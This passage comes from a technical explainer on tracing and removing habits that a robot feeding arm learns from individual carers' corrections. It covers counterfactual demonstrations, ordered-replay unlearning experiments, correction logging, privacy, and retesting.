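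$$\min_{\Delta}\; N(\Delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lvert a_t^{\Delta}-a_t^{h}\rvert<\epsilon \;\text{ at every step } t.$$

Here $\Delta$ is a set of edits, $N(\Delta)$ is the number of features it changes, $a_t^{\Delta}$ is the policy's action in the edited scene and $a_t^{h}$ is the person's action. If changing glass to ceramic is enough, the program shows the person both versions, and the person says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the program copies the person's demonstration with the mug in every available material, and the policy trains on the copies.

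For the feeding arm, a carer would demonstrate a complete bite with the resident who cannot lean. The arm withdraws in the real scene but completes the bite when the scene is edited to show the resident leaning. The carer can then confirm that leaning should not matter.

Twenty people tried the method on 12 simulated failures each. The altered demonstrations made them significantly better at identifying the cause in all three test environments. The gain was largest with a simulated robot arm that handled objects in 29 possible shapes and 81 colours. More accurate answers also led to better policies after retraining. But people answered first from the failure alone and then again with the altered demonstration, so answering a second time may account for some of the gain.

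People recognised that the altered feature mattered for their assigned goal in 79% of the cases where it did. In the other 21%, they could have told the robot to ignore something important. An answer can also be right for only one person. Leaning matters for most residents, even if it doesn't for this one, so the change belongs in this resident's add-on.

The method needs a list of features and a program that can edit them. The search will not find leaning unless someone has put it on the list. In the study, a program supplied the correct demonstrations, but in practice a user would have to provide them.

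Later work uses language models to find the missing feature. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALGAE, in which a language model compares the robot's path with the person's, suggests a feature that could explain the difference, and writes code to measure it. The robot then relearns what the person wants, and the process repeats until the two paths match. In three simulated mazes with a new goal position, the learned preferences scored 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 is ideal. The simulation used the true features to decide when the paths matched, but in a home a person would have to judge this.

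*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to mark which parts of a scene an instruction is about. Training then penalises the robot's reward model if its scores change when only the other parts of the scene change. If someone says only "stay away", the language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path to work out what they were avoiding. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier language-based methods, with up to 4.7 times less data. A language model can probably infer why someone would keep coffee away from a laptop, but it is less likely to recognise one resident's sign for hunger.

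The failure monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* examines the policy's internal features instead. It links these features to the robot's position, movement and surroundings, and changes the features to test how the robot's actions respond. This might show that the arm depends on leaning even if nobody thought to list it, though a person would still have to decide whether that dependence is wrong.

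### Removing one person's influence

If the habit came from the temporary carer, the obvious repair is to delete that carer's corrections and retrain. Pathak and Krishna tested this repair on two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot carries an object through a low or high gap in a wall and puts it down in a goal area. In the second, a three-jointed arm lifts an object over a block and onto a shelf. Three scripted users have four sessions each. They disagree about where to put the object, how fast to move, and either which gap to use (in the first task) or which way the elbow should point (in the second).

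Removing one person's influence should produce the robot that would exist if that person had never taught it. Pathak and Krishna computed this robot by rerunning all the sessions without that person. The other users' corrections in the rerun differ from the logged ones because they are correcting a different robot. If user A teaches the robot to use the low gap, for example, user B later corrects a robot that already heads there. A real operator cannot rerun the sessions, because that would mean asking people to repeat weeks of corrections.

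Pathak and Krishna compared pairs of policies by measuring how differently the two acted in 1,000 situations. Two runs of the goal robot with different random seeds differ slightly, and this difference, the *noise floor*, is about as close to the goal robot as a removal method can be expected to get.

They compared two main methods. One-pass retraining starts from the original policy and trains on everyone else's corrections, mixed together. Ordered replay starts from the checkpoint saved before the person's first session and repeats every later session except theirs, in the original order and with the same random seeds. The table gives the share of the person's influence that remained beyond what training noise explains, so 0 is ideal:

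| Task and type of correction | Ordered replay | One-pass retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, takeovers | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Arm, takeovers | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Delivery, nudges of strength 0.3 | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Arm, nudges of strength 0.3 | +0.26 | +0.25 |

The negative values are possible because ordered replay shares some of its randomness with the goal robot.

With takeovers, ordered replay came as close to the goal robot as training noise allows. One-pass retraining did worse, clearly so on the delivery task, where it ended 1.30 noise floors from the goal robot. This may have been because the other users' corrections still reflected the removed person's influence. To check, Pathak and Krishna had every user correct the original, untaught robot, so that nobody's corrections depended on anyone else's. One-pass retraining still ended 1.30 noise floors away on the delivery task, and its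 error on the arm task fell by only 26%, so most of the error had another cause.

The cause was mainly the loss of session order. Mixing all the sessions together removes the advantage that the last sessions in training have, so one-pass retraining favoured whoever came first in each round of sessions. This was user A when the order was A, B, C, and user C when it was reversed. Replaying the sessions in a random order also ended further from the goal robot. Two attempts to correct one-pass retraining by changing how much of each session's data it used did not help.

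Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, found a similar dependence on order in language models. They trained models on the same four datasets in different orders, then tried to make each model forget one dataset using only that dataset. The results varied with the training order. They also proved, for simpler, linear models, that such methods cannot match retraining for every order. The proof does not cover ordered replay, which also uses the remaining data.

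### Why nudges are harder to remove

A nudge records part of the robot's own action, so another carer's later nudges will contain some of the early withdrawal that the temporary carer taught the robot. Deleting the temporary carer's data leaves those later nudges in the log.

Pathak and Krishna tried seven correction strengths on the delivery task. At strengths from 0.2 to 0.6, ordered replay ended further from the goal robot than noise alone would cause, and no other method they tested reached it either. Up to 0.45, ordered replay also kept too many of the removed person's habits. At 0.8 and above, where most of the recorded action comes from the person, any remaining difference from the goal robot was within the noise. The same was true at 0.1, probably because such weak corrections teach the robot little.

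In the simulation, using the robot's logged actions to rebuild the nudges gave worse results than plain ordered replay at every nudge strength. Suppose the arm stops 10 cm from the lips, and a carer who wants it to come all the way nudges it 3 cm closer. This nudge has a strength of 0.3 because it covers 30% of the remaining distance. Without the removed person's data, the arm would have stopped at 4 cm. Subtracting the logged 3 cm gives a rebuilt correction to 1 cm. But a nudge of strength 0.3 from 4 cm would have moved the arm only 1.2 cm, to 2.8 cm, so the rebuilt correction is too strong.

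Knowing exactly what each user wanted did not solve the problem either. At strengths up to 0.3, it removed 43% to 64% of the error in matching preferences but hardly changed how far the policy's actions were from the goal robot's. The remaining error arose because the removed person had changed which situations the others saw, and the log contains no corrections for situations that never occurred.

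Even after months of small corrections from one user, the operator can restore the robot to the checkpoint from before that user's first session and collect new corrections. This removes everything the robot learned from that user, but also everything it has learned from other users since.

### Carrying on without the person

An operator may want to remove only the bad habit, not every trace of the person who taught it. Pathak and Krishna tested this with a harmful user, H, who wanted the object outside the goal area. After learning from H and two others, the arm succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 60% for an arm trained without H. The researchers then continued training with only the remaining users. The bad placement soon faded because those users corrected it whenever it happened.

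H's choice of gap in the delivery task lasted longer, even though all the remaining users preferred the other gap. The table shows the share of trips on which the robot used H's gap, minus the same share for the goal robot. In each round, every remaining user had one session.

| H's old corrections | At the start | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the replay buffer | +0.66 | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
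| Deleted from the replay buffer | +0.66 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

While H's corrections stayed in the buffer, every later update included some of them. The maker of the feeding arm should therefore delete the temporary carer's data from the buffer as soon as staff suspend learning. With nudges of strength 0.3, H's habit started at only +0.17 and almost disappeared within two rounds. A person's influence through nudges can be impossible to remove exactly even when the habit it leaves is easy to correct.

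Two quicker methods made the robot worse at the arm task. Training the policy to fit one person's corrections less closely lowered success from 0.76 to 0.54. Deleting one person's add-on network lowered it from 0.76 to 0.02, because each add-on had trained while the others were active and had learned to work with them. A maker who gives residents separate add-ons should therefore load only one at a time, during both training and use.

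### Finding out who taught a habit

Ordered replay can also help identify which user caused a habit. The operator leaves out each user's data in turn and measures how much the robot's behaviour changes. With three users, one of them clearly harmful, this method ranked the harmful user as the most influential in 85% to 95% of runs.

Ordered replay was much less useful with six users whose preferences were random. Pathak and Krishna compared its ranking of the users' influence with the true ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. With takeovers, ordered replay scored 0.25. Counting each user's corrections towards the behaviour scored 0.24 and needed no training, while replay took about 18,000 training steps. Replay identified the single most influential user more often than counting did, but still only 45% to 50% of the time. A supervisor can use it to check a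 strong suspicion about one carer, but it isn't accurate enough to divide the blame among several.

All these results come from small networks and scripted people who never changed their minds. The effects were also small. The robot that had learned from everyone was only 1.0 to 1.75 noise floors from the goal robot, so the conclusions depend on averages over many runs. Real carers mix takeovers with nudges and correct the robot inconsistently, and nobody can compute a goal robot to check the result. The language-model experiments support the finding that order matters, but the exact strengths at which removal fails may not apply to a real feeding arm.

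### What the log must hold

To repeat an update exactly, the operator needs its random seed $s_k$ and number of training steps $n_k$, as well as the old policy $\pi_k$, the corrections $D_k$ and the replay buffer $B_k$:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\mathrm{Update}(\pi_k, D_k, B_k; s_k, n_k).$$

If the operator knows the order of the earlier sessions, they can rebuild the buffer from them. They can then reproduce every later policy by starting from the original policy and its demonstrations, provided the training software and hardware give the same results each time.

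| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Who corrected the robot, and when | Finding one person's sessions |
| The situation and the recorded correction | Repeating the update |
| The robot's own action at that moment | Seeing how far the person moved it |
| The order of the sessions | Rebuilding the buffer and training on the latest sessions last |
| The random seed, number of steps and mix of data | Repeating the training exactly |
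| A checkpoint before each update | Saving time, and giving staff a version to return to |

An accident recorder does not store everything needed to trace a bad habit to its cause. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for such a recorder. The recorder stores timestamped sensor readings, motor commands and robot decisions, and overwrites the oldest records when it is full. The draft has no standard fields for training updates or seeds. A recorder built to it could show that the robot's arm withdrew after two seconds at lunch, but not which corrections taught it to do so.

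In the staged exoskeleton accident, every logged value fell to zero when the worker fell, which revealed the loss of power. But a fault had kept the recorder from storing the muscle signals, so the investigators could not be sure whether the worker had pushed a colleague earlier that day.

A complete log is also a privacy risk. For a feeding arm, it would show who ate what, how well they could move, and how that changed. When someone asks to be removed, the log and every checkpoint saved after their first session still contain information about them. Pathak and Krishna therefore say that the operator must delete both once the replay is done. The operator can keep the other people's sessions and the new checkpoints from the replay, but if people nudged the robot, those sessions may still carry traces of the removed person.

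Deleting logs early protects privacy but limits what the maker can undo. If the maker keeps sessions for only 90 days, it cannot use ordered replay to remove the influence of someone who taught the arm six months ago. The maker should choose the retention period before release and tell residents and carers what it cannot remove once that period ends.

### Repairing and retesting

If the cause is a wrong setting, staff can change it. If the arm needs new training data, the data should show the whole task done properly. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a repair in which the operator returns the scene to where the failed attempt began and then performs the entire task by remote control. A correction made partway through teaches the robot only how to recover. For example, if a carer brings the spoon back each time the arm withdraws it, the arm may learn to withdraw and return. A full bite, guided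 from the plate to the mouth while the resident sits still, shows the arm that it should not withdraw at all. These demonstrations take more time, so the operator records them only for selected failures.

The retest should cover the resident who had the problem, the other residents who share the policy, and the usual probe tests. It can show that the arm behaves well again, but not that a person's data no longer affect the policy at all. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to place a cup using 130 demonstrations, 30 of which taught it to release the cup in the wrong place. The arm succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts. After an edit to the network's weights, it succeeded in 18, and a robot retrained without the 30 bad demonstrations succeeded in all 20.

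Yet after the edit, a statistical test could still identify the 30 demonstrations from the policy perfectly, as it could before. None of the edits Li and colleagues tested matched retraining in both the policy's behaviour and the traces left by the removed data. A similar test found hardly any traces in Pathak and Krishna's much smaller networks even before removal, so their results may make deletion look easier than it would be in a large policy.

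A short retest can also miss the habit itself. Another policy in Li and colleagues' study, trained on the same 130 demonstrations, failed in 18 of 20 attempts before any repair. It succeeded only when the cup started in one of two positions, so it would have passed a test that used only those two. Staff should therefore repeat the meals at which the feeding arm withdrew too early, with the same residents and foods, before the arm starts learning again.
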